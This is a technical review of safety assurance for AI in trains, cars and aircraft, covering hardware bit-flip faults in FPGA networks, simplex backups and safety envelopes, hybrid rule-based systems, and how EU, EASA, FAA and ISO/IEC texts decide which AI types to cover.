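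The network that received the faults also differed from the one on the board. The team couldn't inject faults into the board's accelerator, which uses 8 bits for both weights and biases, so they used a version with 8-bit weights and 32-bit biases. They checked that the two versions had almost the same accuracy, but only the biases were still sensitive to bit flips, and the two versions store biases differently. The fault results for the converted networks may therefore not hold for the board.

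### Reliability reviews and safety

Reviews of this research classify it as work on reliability. The main one is *A Systematic Literature Review on Hardware Reliability Assessment Methods for Deep Neural Networks* by Ahmadilivani, Taheri and colleagues (2024), which sorts the methods into fault injection (the most common), mathematical analysis and combinations of the two. Debnath and colleagues cite this review with a later survey and note that most of these methods assess reliability only after developers have decided how to deploy a network. Silva Neto and colleagues' search was likely to miss this kind of research.

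A reliability review can help an engineer estimate how often a fault will change the camera network's answer, but safety assurance also has to establish which changes could hurt someone. Tonetto and colleagues count a fault as critical whenever it changes the top answer, which is a sensible way to compare circuits. On the train, that measure would count mistaking a child for a bush the same as mistaking a bush for a tree.

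The effect of a hardware fault also depends on the rest of the train's systems. A wrong answer on one picture may be harmless if the rule base waits for several pictures to agree. Memon and colleagues' board produced an answer about every 23 or 24 milliseconds, so its 39 wrong answers lasted about 0.9 seconds. A train at 40 km/h travels about 10 metres in that time, and the fault could have lasted much longer without the scheduled reload. Studies that score one picture at a time don't measure how long a fault persists, which is one of the first things an assessor would want to know because of the train's braking distance.

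An engineer would then have to build a safety argument from the fault rates, the dangerous kinds of error and the train's other defences. A reliability review supplies evidence for part of that argument, but someone still has to identify the hazards and show that the defences are enough.

### What hardware standards already provide

DO-254, the aviation guidance for airborne electronic hardware, already gives engineers a process for developing the chip itself. It complements DO-178C, which covers software. Developers following it write requirements for a complex chip, trace them through the design, verify the result and control every change. They must also assess design tools whose errors could end up in the finished product. These activities mainly address systematic faults and would help show that the FPGA carries out the network's calculations correctly. But if the requirement is to run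 this network with these weights, a chip with no faults can meet it even when the network fails to detect pedestrians.

Part 2 of IEC 61508 covers hardware in safety systems more generally. Engineers list the ways each component can fail, estimate how often each failure happens and decide whether it is safe or dangerous. They then work out how many of the dangerous failures the system's own checks would detect. The standard also lists techniques for avoiding design errors in custom chips.

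ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 for road vehicles, and its part 11 gives guidance on semiconductors, including programmable logic and analogue components. Part 11 also explains how to estimate the rate of bit flips and how to use fault injection. Developers of AI hardware can apply much of this guidance directly.

The difficult step is deciding which failures are dangerous. An engineer can usually tell from the design whether a fault in a register that holds the brake pressure is dangerous, but nobody can tell this for one of a network's ten million weights without running the network. Treating every fault as dangerous avoids the problem, but it may force the developer to duplicate everything and accept a large loss of speed.

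The results from ENFOR-SA show that the share of hardware faults that are critical depends heavily on which network the chip runs. If a chip's calculating units had 1,000 random faults in a billion hours of operation, and every wrong answer were dangerous, 1.00% of the faults would be critical with MobileNetV2, causing 10 dangerous failures. With ResNeXt32, 0.11% would be critical, causing about one. At its highest integrity level, IEC 61508 requires a function in continuous use to have fewer than 10 dangerous failures in a billion hours. The same chip could therefore reach that limit with MobileNetV2 but only about a tenth of it with ResNeXt32. Retraining a network could also change the result on the same hardware, so the developer would have to repeat the analysis after each update.

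### Should the cause decide?

Tambon and colleagues excluded hardware errors from their review because the root cause may lie outside the machine learning system. This makes some practical sense, since a failing chip can make any program fail, hardware standards already deal with much of the problem, and every review has to limit its scope.

But the team did not apply the same reasoning to the rest of the review. The cause of an unfamiliar input, such as a fallen tree covered in snow, also lies outside the network, yet the review has a section on recognising such inputs because the danger comes from how the network responds to them. A flipped bit is similar because its effect depends on the number format, the layer, the activation function and the training, most of which machine learning developers choose.

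The exclusion also makes it unclear who should review conversion errors. If a badly chosen scale cuts off the values produced by headlights at night, the chip is still working correctly and the original network was fine. A hardware specialist could reasonably attribute the error to the model, while a machine learning specialist attributes it to the device.

Leaving out the physics of chips is therefore defensible, but the reason given is too broad, because it also excludes research on how networks respond to hardware faults. A developer who relied on the review to design the train's camera network would probably choose an activation function for its accuracy and speed, and wouldn't learn that the choice could make the network several times more or less sensitive to a flipped bit.

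## Where do systems that combine several types belong?

The driverless train's rule base acts on the output of its camera network, so an assessor has to examine the two parts together as well as separately. Engineers build many other combinations. Some add a conventional program that can override a neural network. Others use experts' rules to shape a network, or to choose between the outputs of several learned models when they differ. The first of these arrangements is not a hybrid in the strict sense, because it is machine learning with conventional software around it.

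### A learned controller with a verified backup

The simplex architecture pairs a controller that performs well but is too complex to verify with a simpler backup that engineers have verified. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, trace the idea to a 2001 article by Lui Sha, who is also one of their co-authors. It works in four steps:

1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as a speed.
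2. A switch checks whether the action would keep the system within limits that engineers have shown to be safe.
3. If it would, the system carries out the action.
4. If it would not, the backup takes over.

The switch has to act while the backup can still help. If a train needs 200 metres to stop, a switch that waits until an obstacle is 100 metres away acts too late to prevent a collision, even if the brakes work perfectly. Bansal and colleagues therefore require that, from every state in the safe region, the backup has an action that keeps the system in that region.

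Silva Neto and colleagues describe several tests of this architecture. Phan and colleagues added an optional component that retrains the learned controller after it produces an unsafe command. They tested the system on a simulated ground vehicle, which kept up with a moving target without hitting it, and on a simulated insulin pump, which prevented dangerously low blood sugar and long periods of high blood sugar. Shukla and colleagues built a drone flight controller without the retraining. They tested it in simulation and then with the physical control hardware connected to the simulator, and no collisions occurred.

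The backup can also be AI. In three 2022 projects on driverless vehicles, researchers used learned backups that they had proved safe with mathematical models that overestimate the range of possible outputs. Mehmood and colleagues allowed an unproven AI backup, because their switch looks ahead to check whether the backup will reach a safe state. They found no unsafe situations in simulations of cooperating robots and of aircraft avoiding each other, but the aircraft version needed hundreds of gigabytes of stored tables. If the backup is a neural network, an engineer who added it to avoid analysing the main network may have to analyse both.

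### A limit on the output

A safety envelope limits a network's output without needing a second controller. If the network outputs a speed of 90 km/h where the limit is 60, the envelope lowers it to 60. Kuutti and colleagues put such limits around two neural networks that controlled a simulated vehicle, a deep one and one with fewer layers. The envelope prevented unsafe situations with both, but it had to intervene more often with the smaller network.

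A fixed envelope can be too strict in good conditions or too loose in bad ones, so Lazarus and colleagues used reinforcement learning to create one whose boundaries change with those conditions. Their simulated drones stayed inside it even in strong winds. Silva Neto and colleagues point out that someone must then show that the learned envelope is itself safe, which Lazarus and colleagues did not discuss.

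### Rules that shape a network or reconcile several

Kurd and Kelly put experts' knowledge inside the network as fuzzy rules. Experts write the rules, and training then refines them with data. For example, a rule for an engine controller might be to reduce the fuel slightly if the turbine is rather hot and its speed is rising.

Their case study was a controller for a gas turbine aero-engine, which had to avoid surge (a breakdown of the airflow through the engine), overheated blades and excessive speed. Silva Neto and colleagues report that the results supported the claim that the controller was explainable and met all three safety requirements. They count this research as the first meaningful work on assuring safety-critical AI functions. An assessor needs to check both the rules and the training data with this method, because training can start from a bad rule or make a good one worse if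 the data are bad.

Groza and colleagues' retinal diagnosis tool combines three learned classifiers with a separate set of rules that resolves disagreements between them. The classifiers are a neural network, a decision tree and a support vector machine, which separates classes with a boundary learned from examples. Doctors can follow the decision tree and the rules directly. For the other two models, the team used a program to produce rules that approximate each model's behavior.

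The team tested the tool on images of real retinas whose condition experts already knew. It produced readable rules, each with a degree of confidence. Silva Neto and colleagues note that the team did not quantitatively assess the tool's performance or those confidence figures. A doctor could therefore receive a clear explanation of a wrong diagnosis. If the explanation comes from the approximate rules, it also might not match what the network did.

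### How two good parts can fail together

Reviewing each part separately can give a badly wrong estimate of how often the whole system fails. Suppose a neural network fails once in 1,000 demands and a rule-based monitor misses 1 in 100 failures. If the monitor's misses are independent of whatever made the network fail, both fail together once in 100,000 demands.

Now suppose that the network and the monitor use the same camera, and that a camera fault blinds the monitor in a tenth of the network's failures. The monitor still misses 1 in 100 of the rest. Over a million demands, the figures are:

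| | Independent misses | Shared camera fault |
|---|---|---|
| Network failures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Missed because the camera fault blinds the monitor | 0 | 100 |
| Missed for other reasons | 10 | 9 |
| Total missed | 10 | 109 |

The joint failure rate is now about 1.09 in 10,000, eleven times higher. The network still fails as often as before, and the monitor still misses 1 in 100 when tested with a working camera. Two separate reviews could therefore both be accurate, but an engineer who multiplied their results would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of eleven.

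Better rules would hardly help, because even a monitor that caught every failure detectable from its current input would only reduce the total from 109 to 100. Giving the monitor its own sensor would help much more, provided that the same fog or power cut did not disable both sensors.

The retinal tool could have a similar problem, because all three classifiers would receive the same blurred photograph. If they all make the same mistake, there is no disagreement for the rules to resolve, and only the tool's reference data on the retina could reveal the error.

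### Letting the backup use the network's output

One way to limit shared failures is to design the safety layer that guards the network so that it doesn't use the network's output. Bansal and colleagues say that the standards for cars and airborne software forbid a safety layer from using unverifiable information from machine learning. But a safety layer that works independently has less information, so it has to be more cautious.

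Their earlier design, Perception Simplex, has a safety layer that uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and a conventional algorithm that is certain to detect any obstacle tall enough for its distance. An obstacle at distance x must be at least kx + b tall, where the constants k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This guarantee gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. The drawback is that the safety layer has no information about where the lanes are, so it also makes emergency stops for some obstacles beside the car's path.

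In Synergistic Simplex, the safety layer uses the lane boundaries the neural network detects. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane and ignores anything farther away. The design allows this because lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other's results. It prohibits the safety layer from using any learned function that also feeds the network's obstacle detector, because one fault in that function could make both fail.

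They tested the design in the CARLA driving simulator. To imitate a network that misses an obstacle, they recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each system had ten runs in each situation:

| System | Runs with a collision, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 |
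| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 7 |

When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car never hit it, and the lane information made the car much more useful. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car finished no runs with either safety layer, because the team ended each run when the car stopped. In another simulator, the safety layer sent information about the obstacle to the planning software so that the software could plan a new path, and the car finished 29 of 39 runs. The network used in CARLA could not accept such information, so the team has not yet tested both links in one system.

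The extra link also creates a new way to fail. If lane detection wrongly places an obstacle in the next lane, the safety layer may only release the accelerator when it should brake. The team's formulas show how this changes the risk when both lane detection and obstacle detection have failed. Suppose that the lane fault leads to unsafe driving 20% of the time by itself, that the missed obstacle does so 50% of the time if nothing intervenes, and that the lane fault misleads the safety layer 40% of the time. These figures are invented, but the formulas are not:

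| System | Calculation | Chance of unsafe driving |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | 0.2 | 20% |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 | 36% |
| Network alone | 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 | 60% |

The team accepts the higher figure because Perception Simplex never guaranteed safety when lane detection failed either. This is reasonable if the two faults rarely coincide, but the formulas apply only after both have happened and do not estimate how often that will be. Both detectors process the same camera and lidar data, and the safety layer also relies on lidar, so a lidar failure could affect all three. The proof assumes that no sensor fails. It also assumes that obstacles stand still, although the guarantee still holds for those moving away from the car.

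### Does a sound envelope make the AI's type irrelevant?

Silva Neto and colleagues set out the argument that if an envelope allows only outputs that engineers know to be safe, the AI plays at most a minor role in safety, and the usual methods for conventional systems are enough. It would then hardly matter whether the component inside was a neural network, a rule base or a circuit. For example, engineers on a 1980s railway system certified a checker instead of the optimisation program behind it.

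Machin and colleagues' work on a factory robot, a moving platform with an arm, shows how hard it can be to get a sound envelope. In their 2016 slides, *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)*, Masson, Machin and colleagues report that the hazard analysis produced 13 conditions that the robot must always satisfy. One was that the arm must be folded whenever the platform moves faster than a set speed.

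A monitor that could only apply the brakes would have to keep the platform below that speed at all times, even with the arm folded, which would be safe but needlessly slow. If the monitor can also lock the arm, it can brake only when the arm is out and keep a folded arm locked while the platform is moving fast. Masson and colleagues use a program to search for rules that are both safe and "permissive", meaning that the robot can still reach every state that isn't catastrophic.

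Machin and colleagues call the application to the robot successful in the abstract of *SMOF*, their journal article on the method, but Silva Neto and colleagues judged it only a partial success. Both judgements are defensible, because the method generated usable rules for an industrial robot but the monitor could handle only 7 of the 13 conditions.

A safety monitor cannot detect some hazards. *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, a page from the team's French laboratory, LAAS, lists an airport maintenance robot among the later trials. It measures runway lights by passing a sensor closely over them. Its original lasers could not distinguish a low lamp from a person, so no rule could let it approach lamps while keeping it away from people. The engineers had to add another sensor.

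Other hazards are visible but hard to prevent. The factory robot was not supposed to tilt an open box so far that parts fell out. The monitor could stop the arm from turning, but it couldn't keep an already tilted arm from picking up a box. The engineers considered permitting tilting in the storage area, where parts would fall only a short distance, or giving the monitor a way to lock the gripper.

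Lost performance is also a safety problem because it pressures engineers to loosen the rules. LAAS says that when the program finds no solution, it is often because keeping the robot free to reach every harmless state is difficult. Perception Simplex completed one route in ten beside an obstacle that posed no danger, which suggests how much a cautious safeguard can reduce performance.

Even with a good envelope, safety still depends on the AI inside it. In a 2014 paper, Machin and colleagues required the monitor to have its own sensors, computing and means of intervention. They also assumed that its sensors were perfect, leaving other engineers to achieve this through redundancy and verification. Without that assumption, the envelope can fail when it is needed. If it fails once in every 1,000 times that it has to intervene, a network that needs it a hundred times as often will cause a hundred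 times as many accidents. This is a practical concern, because Kuutti and colleagues' smaller network needed more interventions.

The argument for ignoring the AI's type therefore holds only for hazards that the envelope can detect in time to prevent. For other hazards, engineers need evidence about the AI itself, and how they get it depends on whether the AI's behaviour comes from data or from written rules.

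### Language models that write rules or use symbolic tools

Systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules or logic are now called neurosymbolic AI. Language models have made them easier to build, because a model can write rules or translate a question from everyday language into a form a logic solver can process.

If a language model writes the rules during development and engineers then freeze them, the finished product is a knowledge-based system. Engineers can check it for gaps and conflicts as they would rules written by an expert, but they should be careful about letting the same model write the tests. If the model misreads a speed limit of 40 km/h as 40 mph, it could put the same error into both the rule and the test, and a train travelling at 64 km/h would pass.

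A model that calls a symbolic tool during operation is part of a hybrid system. Suppose a controller asks whether a train may enter a section of track. A language model translates the question for a logic solver but leaves out that a maintenance crew has closed the section. The solver correctly proves from the facts it received that the train may enter. A review of the solver would find nothing wrong, and a review of the model might never test how it translates railway questions into logic. Engineers would have to test that translation and take critical facts, such as closures, directly from the signalling system.

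Such evidence can go out of date quickly. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that the risks of generative AI change with further training, the setting and the scaffolding, which is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. They add that a system's owner may depend on a model that another company updates without notice. An update could change how the model translates the controller's question, even if nobody has changed the solver or the rules.

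### Which reviews would admit these systems?

The two large reviews from 2022 would treat these combinations very differently:

| System | Tambon and colleagues | Silva Neto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Kurd and Kelly's engine controller | Suitable technique and industry, but published before 2015 | Included |
| Phan and colleagues' simplex system | Suitable technique, and one of the two tests involved a vehicle | Included |
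| Machin and colleagues' robot monitor | Unlikely, because the article does not say whether the robot used AI | Included |
| Groza and colleagues' retinal tool | Medical, and published after the search ended | Included |
| Synergistic Simplex | Suitable technique and industry, but too recent | Suitable, but too recent |

The broader scope helped, but Silva Neto and colleagues did not treat combinations as a separate subject. They discussed the robot monitor under safety envelopes, the simplex systems under fail-safe AI, and both the engine controller and the retinal tool under explainable AI. None of their 12 groups of techniques was for hybrid systems, so a reader who wants to know how combined parts fail has to collect the evidence from those three headings.

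A review with a narrower scope may cover only part of a system. AMLAS, the method Paterson and colleagues describe, would suit the three classifiers in the retinal tool but not the rules that reconcile them. The review on safety of the intended functionality would cover a car's network that fails to detect an unfamiliar obstacle, but not a broken camera. Tambon and colleagues also exclude hardware failures, so the camera fault in the invented example could fall outside both reviews, even though it accounts for 100 of the 109 failures the monitor misses.

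## How do regulators and standards decide which types to cover?

When a company seeks approval for a product, the authority will want evidence about every part of it, including types of AI that a literature review may leave out. Regulators and standards writers have taken three approaches to deciding which types to cover. Some began with machine learning and are adding other types. Others wrote one text for all AI but gave most of the detail to machine learning. A third group wrote rules that apply whatever technique the developer uses.

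Many of the recent texts concern aviation, so suppose an aircraft maker builds a taxiing aid from the same three parts as the driverless train. A camera network on an FPGA recognises people and vehicles on the taxiway, a rule base in ordinary software decides whether to warn the pilot or brake, and conventional software applies the brakes. The maker has to find out whether each part legally counts as AI and how to show that each part is safe, and answering the first question doesn't answer the second.

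### What counts as AI in EU law

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act listed AI techniques, including machine learning and expert systems. The Act that legislators passed in 2024 instead uses a general definition, under which an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Because of the word "may", a system that never changes in service can still qualify. Most disputes about whether a system qualifies are likely to be about whether it "infers" its outputs in the sense the Act requires.

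Recital 12, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, names two families of techniques that make inference possible, machine learning and reasoning from encoded knowledge. It also excludes systems based on rules that people alone have defined for carrying out operations automatically. The taxiing aid's rule base seems to fit both the second family and the exclusion, since it reasons from encoded knowledge and people wrote all of its rules.

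In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the definition. They aren't binding, but they help with this problem because they treat expert systems as AI. One example is a medical system that contains the knowledge of several experts and draws conclusions from a patient's symptoms. The important point is therefore whether a system reasons from its rules, and it doesn't matter that people wrote them. The guidelines also describe four groups of systems that fall outside the definition:

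| Group outside the definition | Example |
|---|---|
| Aids to established mathematical optimisation | A learned shortcut that speeds up a conventional weather simulation |
| Basic data processing | A database that sorts and filters records on instruction |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that scores positions with a hand-written formula |
| Simple prediction | A forecast based only on the average of past temperatures |

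The Commission excludes such systems because they can infer only in a narrow way and have little capacity to analyse patterns or adjust their output. That may be sensible for deciding who has legal duties, but a safety engineer should not use the same exclusions to decide what to review. The weather shortcut learned from data, so it can have gaps in its training whether or not it legally counts as AI. The optimisation program behind the 1980s railway safety bag still needed a checker, though it might also fall outside the definition.

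Under the guidelines, "machine-based" covers both hardware and software, so the camera network is an AI system whether it runs on an FPGA or a laptop.

Most of a company's legal duties depend on how people will use its system, so classifying the system as AI does not settle what the company must do. The Act affects aircraft indirectly. Article 108 requires the EU to take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components, and Article 106 does the same for railways. These requirements include human oversight, record-keeping and data quality. Under Article 10, the developer of a system that is not trained has to apply the data requirements only to test data. The article has no equivalent requirements for the quality of a knowledge base. The maker of the taxiing aid could therefore learn from the Act that its rule base is AI, but not how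 to check it for missing rules.

### EASA's stages

EASA began with data-driven AI, its term for machine learning, and has extended its guidance in stages. Before it writes formal rules, it publishes concept papers that set out what it expects to ask for.

| Date | Document | AI types | Automation levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Concept Paper Issue 02 | Machine learning | 1 and 2 |
| 10 November 2025 | Proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | Supervised and unsupervised learning | 1 and 2 |
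| 3 June 2026 | Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Adds level 3 |

The camera network's training was supervised, whereas unsupervised learning finds patterns in unlabelled data. EASA's automation levels are a separate scale. The taxiing aid is at level 1 if it only warns the pilot, and at level 2 if it brakes by itself while the pilot supervises and can override it. At level 3, it would have full authority to decide and act, and a person would step in only after an alert or not at all. Level 0 covers AI that analyses information without dealing directly with a user or contributing to a decision.

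EASA's proposed rules cover fewer types of AI than its later draft concept paper because EASA based them on an earlier one. The terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name Issue 02 as the basis, and that paper's title limits it to machine learning. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the agency would later extend the framework to reinforcement learning, knowledge-based technologies, hybrid systems and generative AI. The maker of the taxiing aid therefore has proposed rules for its camera network, but only a draft concept paper for its rule base.

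Neither text is final. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments on the proposed rules had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. EASA has also promised a second proposal, which will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. Comments on Proposed Issue 03 closed on 12 August, and EASA planned to cover knowledge-based AI, among other subjects, at a conference in Cologne scheduled for 8 to 10 September. On 5 December, EASA's consultation page still offered the proposed version.

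Adding types in stages let EASA write usable guidance for neural networks, which manufacturers most wanted to install, before working out how to assess expert systems. But because the order follows demand, a simple technique can wait years longer than a difficult one. In the 283 pages of guidance available in 2024, most of the sections on data had little to do with products that use a rule base.

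### Knowledge-based AI in the 2026 draft

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a blog post about the foreword and introduction to EASA's Proposed Issue 03, explains how EASA distinguishes knowledge-based AI from ordinary programs. An engineer can trace every hand-written rule in a traditional program, but a knowledge-based system's reasoning engine draws its own inferences, which EASA considers a reason for new oversight.

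According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft has a counterpart to learning assurance, the process EASA devised for machine learning. For knowledge-based AI, the developer has to justify trust in the contents of the knowledge base as well as in the code. The table applies the main ideas to the taxiing aid:

| Part of the draft framework | What it could mean for the rule base |
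|---|---|
| Assess safety, security and ethics first | Work out what could happen if the rules order no braking, or order it needlessly |
| Declare the operating conditions | State the range of speeds, slopes and visibility for which the rules are valid |
| Show that the knowledge is correct, complete and representative | Check every rule with experts and look for gaps across the declared conditions |
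| Show that the system copes with situations its developers did not use | Test it on scenarios that the rules' authors did not choose |
| Explain results to different people | Tell the pilot why the aircraft braked, and keep a record of which rules fired for investigators |

In conventional aircraft software, an engineer traces each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. EASA accepts that engineers cannot do this for much of an AI system's behaviour, so it uses the declared conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. The developer shows that the system produced an output within the limits tested, even if no single requirement predicted that output.

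This substitute suits a neural network better than a rule base. After the taxiing aid has braked, an engineer can list the rules that fired and trace each to the expert who supplied it. The difficulty arises earlier, because several correct rules may together produce a conclusion that isn't in any requirement. The applicant could keep the trace from each rule to its source and use the declared conditions only for what the rules do together, but it would have to persuade EASA that this was enough.

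The word "representative" also needs interpretation. Training data are representative if they contain the situations the system will meet, in suitable proportions. Proportion does not apply to rules, because one rule about snow may cover every snowy taxiway in Europe, and repeating it would add nothing. A rule base could sensibly be called representative if the experts who supplied the rules had experience of the full range of airports and weather, but another assessor could interpret the word differently.

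EASA assumes that nobody can verify every behaviour of a system that learns or reasons, because there are too many possible inputs, so it aims to limit and manage the remaining uncertainty. That assumption is fair for a large knowledge base, but someone could quickly check every case in a rule base that has only twelve. The draft adjusts the depth of most of the work, but it bases this on how much harm a failure could cause and how much authority the AI has. An applicant with a small rule base in a dangerous function might therefore have to argue that a complete check makes some of the other evidence unnecessary.

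A developer might also use a language model to write the taxiing aid's rules. EASA suggests that an AI tool may not need its own formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but should have one if people rely on the output without that check. For generated rules, the developer would have to show that its search for gaps, conflicts and wrong rules was complete and independent of the model.

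### What EASA leaves to the maker of the chip

EASA's draft guidance still covers the camera network when it runs on an FPGA. The draft places each AI model in an "AI constituent", which can be a small piece of a component or a group of components. From the outside, engineers can treat this package as an ordinary part. The development process is shaped like a W, made of two Vs. In the first V, developers manage the data, scenarios or knowledge that determine the model's behaviour. In the second, they implement the model on the equipment that will fly and verify the result. Engineers could examine conversion errors in this second V and use established standards such as DO-254 for the chip.

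The developer still has to choose the methods. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA sets objectives for concepts such as the declared operating conditions, but that regulators have issued no guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. For the taxiing aid, the developer must decide how many pictures to run through the original and converted networks, how much the answers may differ, and whether to inject bit flips into the program or into a model of the circuit. In the ENFOR-SA experiments, the choice between program and circuit model changed the estimated vulnerability about fivefold on average.

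### An AI standard that covers machine learning

Aviation authorities often accept an industry standard as a way to meet their objectives. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and its American partner SAE are writing one for AI, numbered both ED-324 and ARP6983. Its title is *Process Standard for Development and Certification Approval of Aeronautical Products Implementing AI* (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard for developing and certifying AI built into aircraft and ground equipment.

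The draft standard's title refers to "products implementing AI", but its contents are narrower. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) describes the draft as a development lifecycle for "ML constituents", the parts of a product that contain machine learning. An applicant with an expert system could reasonably consult the standard because of its title, but would find no process for building a knowledge base. The standard was still a draft in October 2026, more than a year after EUROCAE had opened it for comment, with publication planned for 31 December.

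The restriction is useful for the camera network because it allows a detailed description of the work. The constituent can include hardware, so the circuit is not a reason to exclude the network. The knowledge in the rule base would need another process, even though the rule base and the network form one product and the rules depend on the network's labels. The applicant would also have to decide which team checks those labels after an update.

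### The FAA's learned and learning AI

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made a different distinction in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, between "learned" AI, which finishes training before it enters service and then stays fixed, and "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. If the taxiing aid's network has fixed weights, engineers can test one version and install it in every aircraft. If each aircraft's network learns from its own journeys, every aircraft soon has a different version, and the original tests become weaker evidence about all of them.

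The FAA's distinction matters a great deal for evidence, but it does not help to classify a rule base. A rule base stays fixed until someone edits it, so it resembles learned AI for change control, even though its rules were not learned. An applicant could borrow the idea of approving one frozen version but would still have to find methods for checking its rules.

AI in hardware can also be either fixed after training or able to keep learning in use. An FPGA can run a network with fixed weights, or it can update weights held in memory, as the spiking network in the neutron tests could. If the chip can update its weights, the developer would need to distinguish intended learning from damage.

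### One text for every type

Outside aviation, many industries start from IEC 61508. Its 2010 edition mentions AI as a way to correct faults and recommends against this at all but the lowest of the standard's four integrity levels. The short description of the technique refers to rules that developers derive from the specification and check against it, so it may have been meant to cover expert systems rather than neural networks. An engineer building the camera network could learn very little from this entry.

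ISO and IEC published a fuller treatment in 2024, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems*. It offers guidance but contains no requirements. It covers AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from equipment controlled by AI, and AI that developers use to design safety functions. It describes an AI system as acquiring data, deriving knowledge from that data and from people, and then using the knowledge to produce outputs. Because some of the knowledge can come from people, this description can also fit expert systems.

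The report sorts AI technology into three classes according to how well an engineer can assure it:

| Class | Meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Existing functional safety standards are enough | A rule base with twelve cases |
| II | Existing standards are not enough, but other methods can fill the gaps | A camera network with suitable tests and safeguards |
| III | No known set of methods is enough | A network that keeps learning in service, with nothing to limit its output |

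The examples are not from the report, and an assessor might disagree with them. The classes are more useful than a list of techniques because two systems of the same type can belong to different classes. For example, a rule base with thousands of rules that use one another's conclusions would probably move from class I to class II. But the developer has to know which methods exist before choosing a class, and applicants with unusual systems tend to lack this knowledge.

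A second scale describes how a product uses the AI. The scale starts with AI that makes decisions automatically inside a safety function. AI tools that engineers use only during development come next, followed by AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, for example by causing more emergencies for that function to handle. The scale ends with AI that the designer has separated well enough that it cannot affect safety. The taxiing aid's network and rule base both belong in the first category if the aid can brake by itself. If a language model had only suggested the rules during development, it would belong with the development tools.

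The report discusses hardware mainly as a source of faults. A failing component can disrupt the order of a program's steps, corrupt a value in memory or distort a sensor signal, so an engineer cannot assess an AI algorithm apart from the machine that runs it. This approach improves on reviews that leave hardware out, and it directs the maker of an FPGA-based system to established hardware standards. The maker still has to find out which weights in a neural network would be dangerous if corrupted.

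After the report, ISO and IEC began writing requirements in a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The drafts apply to all AI technologies unless a clause states otherwise, but their specific details concern machine learning.

An applicant with a knowledge-based system cannot say that the specification does not apply, but has to adapt much of the detail. A general requirement to show that the system behaves correctly under all relevant conditions carries over easily, but advice on dividing data into training and test sets does not, and there is no equivalent advice to look for circular rules. A universal scope is still better than leaving these systems out, because it establishes that a large rule base needs its own evidence. However, it can lead readers to expect more help than they get, as Silva Neto and colleagues' stated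 scope did.

### Rules that do not depend on technique

Regulators can avoid deciding which types to cover by stating only the result they want. For example, European and US rules for large aircraft require that a catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure. Official guidance interprets "extremely improbable" as about once in a billion flight hours. The rules apply equally to neural networks, expert systems and hydraulic pipes.

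Such a target leaves the developer to find the evidence, which is much harder for some types than others. Tan cites a statistical rule that if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in a billion hours by testing alone would therefore take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. Counting failures is enough for a chip's random faults, and a complete check can find the gaps in a small rule base. Neither approach works for the mistakes of a neural network that processes camera images, since there are far too many possible images to check.

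For this reason, developers of conventional aviation software must follow a development process whose strictness matches the harm a failure could cause, rather than estimate how often the software will fail. They therefore have to rely on process standards, so the type of AI matters again.

The Overarching Properties, which came out of work sponsored by the FAA, are an attempt to state what every approved product should have without prescribing a process. Tan notes that the document presenting them is not official guidance. The three properties are:

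- **Intent:** the developers have described the intended behaviour correctly and completely.
- **Correctness:** the product behaves as described under foreseeable conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the description does not call for has no unacceptable effect on safety.

Each property is hard to establish for a different part of the taxiing aid. Intent is a problem for the camera network because no written description of everything that counts as an obstacle on a taxiway would be complete. The rules describe fairly exactly what the aid should do, but the experts may have described the wrong thing. Innocuity is a problem for the FPGA because the developer would have to show that unused circuits and test connections cannot interfere with braking. The properties help identify these questions but don't provide methods for answering them.

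UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, mainly concerns driverless road vehicles. The developer must write a safety case for the whole vehicle and have someone independent assess it. The standard contains long lists of subjects for the case to address, including mistakes that earlier developers have made. Some items are mandatory, but a developer can leave out others with a good reason. The standard does not require a particular algorithm, type of sensor or number of test kilometres.

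The common complaint about UL 4600 is that users must supply the technical detail themselves. For example, a developer may have to argue that its training data cover the vehicle's surroundings, with no guidance on how many pictures of children in the rain are enough. The standard does discuss machine learning, so it is less general about that than about some other types. For a rule base, the developer would have to come up with the claim that the rules give exactly one order for every case, then find a method to support it. The nuclear industry's guidelines from the 1990s would be a good place to look, but the developer may not know of them. For an FPGA, the developer would bring in fault rates and evidence from hardware standards.

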